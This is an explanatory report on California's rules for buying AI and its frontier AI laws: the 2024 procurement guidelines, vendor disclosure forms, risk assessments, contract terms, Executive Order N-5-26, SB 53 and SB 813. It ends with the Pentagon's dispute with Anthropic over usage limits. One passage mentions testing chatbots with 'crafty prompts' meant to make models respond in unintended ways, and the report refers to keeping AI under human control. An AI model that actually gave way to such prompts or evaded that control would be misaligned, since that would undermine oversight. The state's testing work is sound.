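# State government AI purchasing rules and state frontier AI laws

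## What is a state AI purchasing rule, and how does it differ from a frontier AI law?

A state artificial intelligence (AI) purchasing rule sets conditions on the AI products a US state buys through procurement, the process by which a public body chooses, contracts for and pays for goods and services. A purchasing condition is something a vendor must do, disclose or promise to win or keep a government contract. A frontier law is a state statute that puts safety, disclosure or reporting duties on developers of the most powerful AI models, whether or not those developers sell anything to the state. The statute itself defines which very large models count as frontier models.

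California has gone furthest with both AI purchasing rules and frontier AI laws. Of the world's top 50 private AI companies, 32 are based there, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). In March 2024 the state published guidelines for buying generative AI (GenAI), meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

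### How a state buys technology

Suppose a state tax department wants a chatbot to answer the public's questions. It first issues a solicitation, a document that describes what it needs and the terms on which it will buy. Vendors submit bids, staff score them against the criteria in the solicitation, and the department chooses a vendor and signs a contract. The contract sets what the vendor must deliver, how it must handle state data, what it must report, and what the state may do if the vendor breaches the contract.

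An AI rule can apply at any of these steps. In California, departments must assess the risk of a GenAI product while they evaluate bids, and if they find the risk moderate or high, they must consult the state's technology department before the award, according to the State of California's *Evaluation and selection*. Under the California Department of General Services' *Special Provisions* (2025), the solicitation and contract must then also include special GenAI terms. A vendor that refuses a term before the award risks losing the sale, whereas after the award the state must rely on the remedies in the contract.

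Much state buying happens without a separate competition for each purchase. California negotiates standing contracts, which it calls leveraged procurement agreements, and public bodies then order from the supplier without further competitive bidding. According to the California Department of General Services' *Leveraged Procurement Agreements*, many of these contracts are open to cities, counties, school districts, community colleges and the two state university systems as well as state departments. One common form, the master agreement, fixes prices and terms for all later orders. Departments' orders are subject to limits. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation's *Operations Manual*, for instance, refers its buyers to a separate document for the maximum order size. States also buy together through NASPO ValuePoint, a cooperative program of the states' procurement officials,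 in which one state leads the solicitation and others can buy from the resulting contracts. A condition in a standing agreement can therefore affect many buyers at once.

The company that signs a state's software contract is often not the company that made the software. Under California's Software Licensing Program, which dates from 1994, the state negotiates discounts with software publishers, and authorized resellers hold the contracts that pass those discounts on. *California Software Licensing Program (SLP)*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, describes this arrangement. The California Department of General Services' *Software Licensing Program (SLP)* (2025) is a typical contract, signed with the reseller IT Devices Online, and includes the state's general terms for information technology and a separate set for cloud services. Buying through a reseller is convenient for most software,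 but it creates a difficulty for AI because the firm that signs a promise about a model's safeguards may have had no part in training or testing the model. The promise then applies to the developer only if the reseller has to obtain it from the developer.

### Which rules bind, and who can undo them

California's rules on AI sit in guidelines, policy manuals, executive orders and statutes, and these differ a good deal in force.

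A guideline is an agency's instruction or advice on how to do a piece of work, and the agency can rewrite it without a vote of the Legislature. Despite their name, the 2024 purchasing guidelines were binding on departments. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 24-01* put them into practice, and Government Technology reported that the accompanying letter set a firm deadline of April 30, 2024, for every solicitation to ask vendors to identify any GenAI in their offer. The rules were fragile because they rested on an executive order and an agency's letter.

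A policy manual holds the standing rules for state departments. In February 2025, the California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025) announced generative AI (GenAI) policies in the State Administrative Manual and its companion volumes. The California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy Introduction* applies them to all GenAI that a state entity procures or develops. Once a rule is in the manual, it becomes part of routine administration, and officials have to revise the text to remove it. But those officials answer to the governor, who can have the manual changed.

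The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* defines an executive order as a policy directive from the governor to state agencies. California Governor Newsom's order on AI vendors, *Executive Order N-5-26* (March 30, 2026), is a narrow example. It asks two departments to recommend new vendor certifications within 120 days, and only where existing procurement statutes and regulations allow. Its closing paragraph states that it creates no rights a person could enforce in court. DLA Piper's *California Governor issues Executive Order on AI procurement standards* (2026) notes that companies have no new obligations until agencies write the recommendations into contracts. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

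Unlike ordinary executive orders, orders that a governor makes under California's emergency law have "the force and effect of law", according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 8567*. SCOCAblog's *The Governor's Powers Under the Emergency Services Act* notes that California's constitution expressly separates legislative from executive power. Outside an emergency, a governor cannot ordinarily create duties for private companies by executive order. A successor can withdraw an ordinary order by signing another.

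A statute must pass both houses and usually needs the governor's signature, and repealing it takes another statute. Some of the state's GenAI purchasing policy is already set by statute. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11549.65* requires agencies to consider buying GenAI where it could improve government operations, which encourages purchases but places no requirements on vendors. The 2025 technology letter also cites statutes alongside Newsom's 2023 order, so the manual would still have some legal support if a later governor withdrew that order.

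On November 3, 2026, California's voters chose Xavier Becerra to replace Newsom (Kuang, *It's official*, 2026). Once in office, Becerra could rescind N-5-26 on his own, but not SB 53. Experts had told the Daily Bruin that the election might change the state's approach (*California's AI regulations could shift with November governor's race, experts say*, 2026). On frontier safety, at least, Becerra has promised to go further than Newsom. In *What they are saying* (Governor of California, 2026), a collection of reactions to new safety recommendations, he pledged to work with the Legislature from January to put standards, independent verification and shutdown authority into law.

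Executive orders and statutes can also affect each other. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, gives the state until January 1, 2028 to set requirements for independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI models and systems for safety risks. Nine days later, in N-9-26, Newsom used his authority over state staff to move that deadline up to May 1, 2027. He could not make developers use the new organizations, because the statute expressly does not require this for developing or deploying AI in the state (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). He instead asked for recommendations on changing the law, which revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, as Kuang (2026) notes in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. In early December, Newsom announced plans for another order that would let agencies prepare for AI safety bills that had not passed, so that they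 could "hit the ground running" (KQED, *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws*, 2026). Any new duties for companies would still require the Legislature to act.

### Frontier models, frontier developers and the reach of each rule

"Frontier" has an exact meaning in these laws. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, the elementary calculations of a computer. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and ten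 thousand such chips would need almost four months.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. It counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's heavier duties apply to this group. In November 2026, the state published recommendations that would also include companies that invest heavily in AI research and development, whatever their revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing of frontier AI, endorsed that change.

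Purchasing rules bind only companies that want to sell to the state. A developer that dislikes California's terms can decline to bid and still sell to private customers there. If it does bid, the state can enforce its conditions by rejecting the offer, withholding the award, ending the contract or, for serious misconduct, temporarily barring the company from future contracts. SB 53 applies to covered developers whether or not any public body in California buys their products. A large developer that violates it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can seek. Lawyers drew the same distinction when Executive Order N-5-26 appeared. Morgan Lewis' *California Executive Order Expands AI Oversight Through State Procurement* (2026) contrasts safeguards in public contracts with generally applicable legal obligations, and Pillsbury's *California Executive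 Order N-5-26* treats the order as a use of purchasing power instead of sweeping regulation of the private sector.

The two rules cover only some of the same companies. A small firm that sells a department a transcription tool built on a modest model has to satisfy the purchasing rules but does not have to comply with SB 53. A frontier developer with no government customers has to comply with SB 53 but not the purchasing rules. N-5-26 mainly addresses illegal content, harmful bias and civil liberties, while SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A vendor could therefore meet every bias and privacy term in a state contract without doing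 anything about catastrophic risk.

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Congress can expressly override state rules on a subject, and a valid federal law can also displace state law by conflicting with it or leaving no room for it. State AI statutes currently face this threat. In a framework published on March 20, 2026 (the date given by Tech Jack Solutions), the Trump administration urged Congress to preempt state AI regulation.

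### The California agencies

The Government Operations Agency (GovOps) oversees much of the state's internal administration, including two departments with a role in AI purchasing. The Department of General Services (DGS) runs purchasing and negotiates the standing contracts, while the Department of Technology (CDT) sets technology policy and advises on risky GenAI purchases. Under SB 53, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents and their confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It has no comparable role in purchasing.

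GovOps now works on both state AI purchasing and frontier AI regulation. It has led the state's own GenAI program since 2023, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order*, and N-5-26 directed it to propose tougher rules on which contractors the state may exclude. On the frontier side, SB 813 requires it to designate the independent verification organizations. It also wrote the November 2026 recommendations, in consultation with Cal OES and outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these call for state-set safety standards, mandatory outside verification and power to order a shutdown in an emergency. CDT also works in both areas, since SB 53 requires it to review the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer every year, with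 the first report due by January 1, 2027.

### Timeline

- September 6, 2023: Newsom signs Executive Order N-12-23, which starts the state's work on GenAI purchasing.
- March 2024: California publishes its GenAI purchasing guidelines.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, an earlier and stricter frontier bill.
- February 2025: CDT announces GenAI policies in the state's administrative manuals.
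- June 2025: Experts whom Newsom convened publish their report on frontier AI policy.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which takes effect on January 1, 2026.
- March 20, 2026: The Trump administration urges Congress to preempt state AI regulation.
- March 30, 2026: Newsom signs N-5-26, the order on AI vendors.
- September 9, 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 on independent verification organizations.
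- September 18, 2026: Newsom signs N-9-26, which asks GovOps how to strengthen the frontier laws.
- November 18, 2026: The state publishes GovOps's recommendations for mandatory frontier standards.

Purchasing rules and frontier regulation have advanced side by side, but observers disagree about how much the purchasing rules matter. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* credits N-5-26 with giving AI guardrails "teeth", while Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the same order "legally modest". Frontier developers are already subject to SB 53, and the Legislature may soon require more of them, so it is unclear whether the state's power as a customer adds pressure that its statutes do not.

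## What must a vendor do under California's 2024 purchasing rules?

Under California's 2024 rules, a vendor must disclose the GenAI in its offer, answer a short set of questions about it, and accept contract terms on data, errors and later changes. The buying department does most of the remaining work, including the risk assessment.

### What the governor ordered

The rules began with Executive Order N-12-23, which Newsom signed in September 2023. The State of California's *Executive order* gave GovOps, DGS, CDT and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center until January 2024 to issue guidelines for buying and using GenAI. The guidelines had to address safety, algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and notice of when GenAI had generated material. By January 2025, GovOps, DGS and CDT also had to update the state's project approval, procurement and contract terms. Departments under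 Newsom's authority had to list their existing high-risk uses of GenAI within 60 days and consider pilot projects by July 2024.

The order's preamble lists bioterrorism and cyberattacks among the risks of GenAI, but Newsom assigned the most severe dangers to security officials rather than buyers. Two centers within Cal OES had to lead an analysis of how GenAI could threaten California's critical energy infrastructure, including through mass casualty events, and then give the governor a classified briefing. Any public recommendations had to cover how to test and monitor systems for unintended behavior and how to keep them under effective human control. For updates to contract terms, the order referred officials to the purchasing guidelines and to separate guidelines on vulnerable communities, but it did not require anyone to apply the security analysis to contracts.

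### The March 2024 guidelines

The guidelines came out on March 21, 2024. The main document, the California Government Operations Agency's *State of California GenAI Guidelines for Public Sector Procurement, Uses and Training* (2024), lists what departments must do and served as interim guidance until a final policy in 2025. The California Department of Technology's *State of California Generative AI Toolkit for Procurement, Use, and Training* supplies the mandatory wording and the workflows, although its introduction tells staff not to treat it as a policy document. On the same day, the California Department of General Services sent purchasing officers bulletin P-03-24, *Initial Procurement Guidance Applicable to ALL Purchases* (2024), which announced that the toolkit's procurement requirements were now part of the State Contracting Manual.

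The guidelines set out ten steps that departments "must" follow when they procure GenAI, and a bidder that ignored the disclosure step risked disqualification. Jeffery Marino, who directed the state's Office of Data and Innovation, said departments should see the guidelines as "tools, not rules", according to StateScoop's *‘Tools, not rules’*. His description doesn't fit these mandatory steps, but it fits the decision to buy fairly well, because each department makes that decision itself and, as Marino stressed, answers for the consequences.

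The privacy group EPIC reviewed the guidelines a day after their release in *California Issues New Generative AI Procurement Guidelines* (2024). EPIC counts them among the first state efforts to set specific rules for how government buys and uses AI, and notes that they match many of its own recommendations, such as testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. It also points out that they cover only generative AI. They would not apply to a conventional fraud-detection model, for example, even though such a model can wrongly flag a benefits claim.

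The guidelines divide purchases into intentional and incidental. A purchase is intentional if the department seeks a GenAI product to meet a business need. It is incidental if the department seeks something else and either the department or the vendor finds that one component uses GenAI. Buying a records system with a built-in summarizing feature would be incidental.

To prepare for incidental purchases, all departments had to make an executive, usually the chief information officer (CIO), responsible for monitoring GenAI, send executives and purchasing staff to training, and review their acceptable use policies. A department planning an intentional purchase also had to identify the business need before seeking vendors, involve the employees who would use the tool, assess the risks, test the system before launch, and set up a standing GenAI team. The distinction matters much less for vendors,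 because the disclosure requirement and the CIO's risk evaluation apply to both kinds of purchase.

### One purchase, from need to award

Suppose a state benefits department is considering an assistant that talks to callers and looks up their cases, to cut waiting times on its phone line. A software publisher makes the assistant, and a frontier developer trained the model it runs on, but the department would sign its contract with a reseller. This arrangement is likely because, since February 2025, the California State Administrative Manual's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction* has required executive-branch departments to get online GenAI services either from CDT or through the Software Licensing Program and its resellers.

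Before involving a vendor, the department must describe the problem and explain why GenAI would help more than conventional AI or ordinary data analysis. No outside official reviews the answer at this stage, but CDT will discuss the business need later if the risk is found to be moderate or high. The department's designated purchasing contact must also have completed the state's GenAI procurement training, which existing contacts had to finish by April 30, 2024.

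In 2024, DGS barred departments from buying GenAI without a written solicitation. Under the original disclosure clause, bidders had to report any GenAI that their product included or made available, even if it came from third parties or subcontractors. The definition covered an assistant that composes its own answers, but not every chatbot; a scripted phone menu, for example, would not count. Under the clause, failure to disclose "will result in disqualification" and could void the contract. Elsewhere, the toolkit was less strict and provided that a department "may" treat a bid without the disclosure form as nonresponsive.

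The state narrowed this clause in February 2025. Under the California Department of General Services' *Chapter 2300* (2025), part of the State Contracting Manual, bidders must report any GenAI they will deliver to the state. They must report GenAI they use in their own work only if it "materially impacts" the functionality of a state system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract. Failure to report now "may" lead to disqualification. The California State Administrative Manual lists writing source code, examining non-public data and drafting reports without human review as examples of material impact. A consultant who uses a chatbot for a first draft and then checks it carefully probably no longer has to tell the state. The reseller in the call-centre case must disclose under either version because it is selling GenAI.

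In 2024 the reseller also had to complete a statewide vendor form, Standard Form 1000. The July revision, the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2024), contains six questions:

- the name and version of the model, its number of parameters, and the names and owners of all models in the product
- the owner of the application
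- a description of the product
- its use cases
- the subject area for which it is designed
- how the vendor makes sure that the system does not adversely affect decisions on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice

The answer to the first question names the frontier developer, and the reseller may have to ask that developer for the parameter count. The application's publisher could probably answer the rest. The form sets no pass mark for the last question, but the department considers the answer in its risk assessment, and a poor one could lead it to reject the bid.

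Officials knew that resellers might not be able to tell which products contained GenAI. At a 2024 vendor forum, Angela Shell of DGS said the state was asking resellers to work with original manufacturers to identify products that might contain it, according to GovTech's *CDT, DGS to Begin Requiring Vendors to Report Generative AI*. Only the reseller signed the form, even if the manufacturer contributed to it. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, assured vendors that the state would not use the form to punish them.

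The state retired the form in February 2025. In the California Department of General Services' *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025), the department's lawyers described the new arrangement as shifting the duty of notification to the bidder. Departments now decide how bidders should give notice. The California Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation kept its own form under the old title, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Reporting and Factsheet* (2025), and adapted it to the narrower disclosure test.

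Once the reseller has disclosed the assistant, the department's CIO must complete a risk assessment. This became mandatory on July 1, 2024. The version from that summer, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2024), already stated that departments should use GenAI to improve their work and not to replace services to the public. In the current version, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), the CIO rates the damage that a security failure could do, the type of data and the use. The highest of these ratings becomes the overall level:

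| Level | Typical systems |
|---|---|
| Low | Grammar checkers, translation and summarizing tools, spam filters |
| Moderate | Chatbots, customer service tools, code generators, systems that assess eligibility for services |
| High | Systems that process personal or confidential data, or inform safety decisions such as water treatment ratios |

The assistant rates as high risk because it opens callers' case files. It would rate as moderate risk if it gave only general information from public web pages. The rating does not depend on the underlying model's capability, so the same frontier model could be low risk in a grammar checker and high risk on a benefits line.

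The department's information security officer and CIO sign the first part of the assessment. If the risk is moderate or high, the corresponding officers at the parent agency sign a second part. Since August 2025, the CIO has also had to confirm that the department's labor relations officer has reviewed the form. No one from the reseller, the publisher or the developer signs it.

If a purchase is rated high-risk, the department must consult the California Department of Technology (CDT) before awarding the contract. Until July 1, 2024, CDT's Technology Letter 24-01, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Inventory, Procurement, and Risk Assessment*, required a consultation for every GenAI purchase, whatever its risk. Since February 2025, departments have had to send CDT all their risk assessments, and CDT can also call them in to discuss a low-risk purchase.

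The consultation covers mandatory safeguards. A person must verify the assistant's output. Callers must still get the same level of service if the system fails. State data must stay in the United States, and the system must be opted out of features that would use the data to train commercial models. The reseller can promise this opt-out only if the developer or the publisher has a setting or contract that keeps the data out of training.

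If the answers are poor, CDT can recommend conditions or make the department resubmit its documents. The department cannot sign a contract for a moderate- or high-risk product until CDT reviews the special contract terms, and the state may reject bids that carry "an unacceptable level of risk". The department still makes the final choice, and CDT does not license products. Outsiders cannot easily see how strictly officials apply these tests, because the toolkit treats completed vendor forms and risk assessments as confidential and exempt from disclosure.

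### How far the contract reaches

The California Department of Technology (CDT) tried out special GenAI contract terms on purchases during 2024, and in February 2025 the California Department of General Services (DGS) added standard GenAI terms to its model contracts. The standard terms are Section 22 of DGS's *Information Technology General Provisions Cloud Computing Services* (2025). DGS's *Generative AI ITGP* contains a version of the section that still refers to the old vendor form. The special terms for riskier purchases are in CDT's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025). Departments and vendors need the state's prior approval to change any of this wording, according to the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*.

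The reseller makes all these promises in the call-centre case, but it can keep only some of them alone:

| What the reseller promises | Type of term | Who must act to keep the promise |
|---|---|---|
| To report GenAI it has not reported before | Standard | Reseller, if the publisher or developer tells it |
| To keep non-public state data out of AI training unless the state agrees in writing | Standard | Every company that receives the data, including the developer |
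| To accept liability for hallucinations that harm the product or its output | Standard | Reseller |
| To supply GenAI that is non-discriminatory and reasonably well designed to avoid dangerous effects | Standard | Publisher and developer |
| To give the state security logs and latency statistics free of charge | Special | Whichever company hosts the system |
| To measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of training data, and share the data on request | Special | Developer, for the underlying model |
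| To put a watermark or other digital identification on generated content | Special | Publisher or developer |

The training-data term reaches furthest up the supply chain. The standard terms define GenAI training data as anything used to "train, tune, test, or validate" a GenAI system. Read literally, the special provisions would entitle the state to examine and audit the data behind the frontier model. A reseller does not have that data, and a publisher that only licenses the model probably does not either. To avoid signing a promise it could not keep, the reseller would need the developer's cooperation or the state's agreement to a different term.

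A requirement in the California State Administrative Manual is easier to meet. For moderate- and high-risk uses, the department must ensure that "vendors and suppliers" document how they developed and trained their systems, including the origin of the datasets and any pre-trained models. The phrase "vendors and suppliers" is broad enough to include the frontier developer. Some of this information should already be public, because a 2024 statute, AB 2013, requires disclosure of the data used to train GenAI models (California Department of Technology, Technology Letter 25-01).

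If the reseller fails to report GenAI that has a material impact, the state can treat the failure as a breach of contract. It can also end the contract, add the special provisions at no extra cost, or order the reseller to stop supplying the unreported GenAI. These remedies apply to the reseller because it signed the contract. They would affect the developer indirectly, through a lost sale or through the terms of its own contracts with the publisher and reseller.

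After launch, the department's contract manager must keep checking the assistant for errors, fabricated content, bias and decisions that need a person. A "GenAI subject matter expert" helps. Under the toolkit, anyone who has completed the state's required technical and business training qualifies. The manager must also watch for changes to GenAI that the vendor has already reported.

Frontier models complicate this because developers replace them often. The vendor's own duty covers "previously unreported" GenAI, but it is unclear from the terms whether that includes a new version of a reported model. Under the 2024 guidelines, a contract amendment that changed the underlying technology had to go back to CDT, but a developer can update a model without anyone amending the state's contract.

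The department must also record the purchase in the state's financial system, starting the item's description with "GenAI" so that officials can find such contracts later. The 2024 guidelines called for an inventory of every GenAI use, intentional or incidental. Under the 2025 manual, executive-branch departments still track their uses but submit only the high-risk ones to CDT, and only when it asks. The benefits department's assistant would be on that list.

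### Dangerous capabilities, model security and pre-release testing

The purchasing rules contain very little about the dangers that frontier laws address. The guidelines require departments to test before launch, but the purpose is to reduce bias and inaccurate information in their own services. Departments do not have to find out what tests the developer ran before releasing the model.

A few of the sample safeguards in the 2025 risk assessment resemble frontier safety work. For internal chatbots, the assessment suggests a test plan with "crafty prompts" that try to make the model respond in unintended ways. For coding tools, it suggests strong access controls on model repositories and training environments. Departments adapt these examples to their own purchases, and the safeguards protect the state's use of a model more than the developer's own systems.

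None of the vendor form, the mandatory safeguards or the special provisions requires anyone to report whether a model could help a user make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They also don't cover how the developer protects the model's weights, the learned numerical values a thief would need to copy it. The standard promise about avoiding dangerous effects might cover some of this, but it includes no test or threshold. Departments must also evaluate moderate- and high-risk vendors against the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework. A determined official could use that evaluation to ask about dangerous capabilities, although the topics listed in the manual are privacy, bias, incident reporting, data protection and documentation.

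A reasonable argument for this design is that a benefits department can judge whether an assistant gives callers wrong answers or leaks their files, but has little ability to judge whether the model could help design a pathogen.

### SB 896 and the later revisions

Some of Newsom's order became law on September 29, 2024, when he signed the Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act. The act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024), requires Cal OES to analyze, "as appropriate", how GenAI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could lead to mass casualties. It covers critical infrastructure in general, while the 2023 order started with energy infrastructure. Cal OES must give the analysis to the governor, with recommendations where appropriate, and send the Legislature a high-level summary each year.

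The recommendations can include action by private companies, but the statute does not require companies to follow them or to give Cal OES any information. It also does not require departments to consider the analysis when they choose a vendor. The state has continued to treat this work as a security matter, and in August 2026 the California Governor's Office (2026) announced an AI-focused defense initiative at the Cybersecurity Integration Center, which supports operators of critical infrastructure.

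SB 896's disclosure rules affect the call-centre assistant more directly. When a department uses GenAI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits, it must tell them so and explain how to reach a human employee. The disclaimer must come at both the start and end of a phone call and stay on display throughout an online chat. The department has the legal duty, so it needs a product that can deliver these notices.

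The 2024 requirements for vendors remain in agency documents because the Legislature did not include them in the statute. SB 896 does not require GenAI disclosure by bidders, risk assessments for individual purchases or consultation with CDT.

Officials have revised the rules several times. In mid-2024 they clarified that every GenAI purchase needs a risk assessment, whatever its expected risk, as GovTech reported. In February 2025 they exempted a list of low-risk purchases, including office supplies and subscriptions to online content, and any other use CDT considers low risk. CDT clarified the wording of the subscription exemption that November, according to the California Department of General Services' *Revision Summary* (2025).

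The California Department of Technology also created a separate form for everyday office tools, the *GenAI Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025). Departments can use it only for tools that handle public information and play no part in automated decisions. Together, the revisions have reduced what vendors must disclose when they bid, but the 2025 contract terms have expanded the commitments that winning vendors make.

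## What did California's 2026 order on AI vendors add?

In Executive Order N-5-26, Newsom gave state officials five sets of tasks, most of them due within 120 days. Some of that work could lead to new conditions on AI vendors, but the order itself did not change any term in their contracts with California. The certifications in the order would be new because they would deal with the company, including how it stops other people from misusing its technology, whereas the 2024 rules deal mainly with the product a department is buying.

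| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DGS and CDT | Recommend new certifications for vendors | July 28, 2026 |
| 2 | The state's chief information security officer, then DGS and CDT | Review new federal supply chain risk designations and issue guidance if one is improper | None |
| 3 | GovOps, consulting DGS and CDT | Recommend reforms to the rules on excluding contractors | July 28, 2026 |
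| 4 | GovOps and several departments | Expand the state's own use of GenAI | July 28, 2026 |
| 5 | CDT, with GovOps | Issue guidance to departments on watermarking AI-generated images and video | July 28, 2026 |

Sections 4 and 5 mostly concern the state's own staff. Employees were to get easier access to vetted GenAI tools and more training, and the public was to get a pilot website or app that groups services by life event, such as finding a job. These tasks would make the state a bigger customer for AI. GovOps also had to publish a toolkit on collecting less personal data, with "special contract provisions" that departments could use.

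### Certifications on misuse, bias and civil rights

In section 1, the Governor of California asked for certifications that would let companies "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards. An attestation is a vendor's signed statement about its own policies or practices. The order lists three subjects:

- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent
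- the use of models that display harmful bias, or that lack governance to reduce the risk of it
- breaches of people's rights and liberties, which cover free speech, voting and human autonomy as well as freedom from unlawful discrimination, detention or surveillance

Under the existing 2025 contract terms, the reseller of the benefits department's phone assistant promises that the assistant is non-discriminatory. A certification on illegal content would instead concern problems the department would probably never encounter on its phone line, such as members of the public using the same developer's models to make sexual images of real people. Only the developer could explain its safeguards against that. Section 1 refers to entities seeking state business and "their technologies", but a reseller may have no AI technology of its own, so DGS and CDT would have to decide whether the developer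 must sign too. Ropes & Gray identified other open points, including whether the certifications would extend beyond generative AI and whether vendors would need documents or outside validation to support them.

Section 1 leaves officials a lot of discretion. The certifications "may be incorporated" into state contracting, and only "where consistent with existing procurement statutes and regulations". DGS and CDT therefore could not use the order to get around a purchasing statute, and Newsom did not commit to adopting anything they proposed. In its press release, *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order*, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom said the aim was to "explore stronger AI standards". The law firm Wiley went further than the order's text in its client alert, *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement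 Standards* (2026), which describes the order as directing the two departments to "implement new trust and safety obligations".

Catastrophic risk is not on the list. However, the list follows the words "including but not limited to", and the safeguards' stated purpose is "to protect public safety", so the departments could have proposed a certification on frontier safety without a new order.

Attestations are fairly weak unless someone checks them. A company can truthfully attest that it has a policy against harmful bias even if the policy works badly. Requiring vendors to explain the policy helps somewhat, because officials could compare their answers. Ropes & Gray notes that a company that misrepresented its safeguards could face liability under existing laws on false claims and contracting fraud. That should deter lies, but a company that honestly described a poor policy would face little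 risk under those laws.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that DGS and CDT delivered their recommendations or that Newsom published or adopted any. In N-9-26, signed more than seven weeks after the deadline, Newsom credited his 2023 order with guidelines, reports and pilot projects, but described only the aims of N-5-26. If new certifications had existed by then, he would have had an obvious reason to mention them.

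### The 2024 bill that would have put vendor standards in statute

The Legislature had already tried to make AI contracts depend on state standards. Senator Steve Padilla's SB 892, as introduced in 2024, would have required CDT to set safety, privacy and nondiscrimination standards for AI services and barred the state from contracting with providers that failed to meet them.

Lawmakers changed the bill considerably before passing it. The final version focused on automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about people. It would have required CDT to adopt regulations setting a risk management standard for these systems. Starting six months after those regulations became final, a state agency could have signed a contract for such a system only if the contract included a completed risk assessment, procedures for monitoring harmful incidents, and risk controls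 for the agency, the vendor or both.

Newsom vetoed SB 892 in September 2024, the same month he signed SB 896. He said SB 892 would disrupt ongoing technology projects and make them slower and more expensive.

SB 892 would have been stricter than N-5-26 in that it barred an agency from signing a contract without the required terms. It would also have covered conventional decision software, which the 2024 guidelines leave out. But its final version dealt with the risks of the system the state was buying and would not have required a developer to explain how it polices its other users.

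### Excluding companies that have lost in court

Public buyers generally award contracts only to "responsible" bidders, those with the capacity and integrity to perform. They can also suspend or debar a company, excluding it from government contracts for a period because of its conduct. Section 3 of N-5-26 required GovOps to recommend reforms to these powers so that state bodies would not contract with companies "judicially determined to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties".

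The word "judicially" narrows this considerably. A lawsuit, a regulator's investigation or a settlement in which the company admits nothing would not ordinarily count. Officials would not have to decide for themselves whether a company had violated anyone's rights, which protects vendors from politically motivated exclusions. But a company could keep selling to the state for years while a court case proceeded.

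The order leaves GovOps to decide whether an exclusion would wait for an appeal, how long it would last, and whether a ruling against one subsidiary would affect the whole corporate group. If a court ruled against a frontier developer, the state could exclude that developer as a contractor and still buy its models through a reseller, unless the new rule also covered the maker of the product. It is also uncertain whether a state may lawfully exclude a company for conduct unrelated to its contract.

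### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Section 2 concerns supply chain risk designations, which are federal findings that a company's products endanger government systems. These designations restrict federal purchases from the company. CalMatters tied the section to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops Claude.

The main facts are undisputed, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.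 These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

In fall 2025, while the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes possible things "existing law was not written to address". Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

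On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The district court later treated the threat to invoke the act as evidence against him, because it implied that Claude was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

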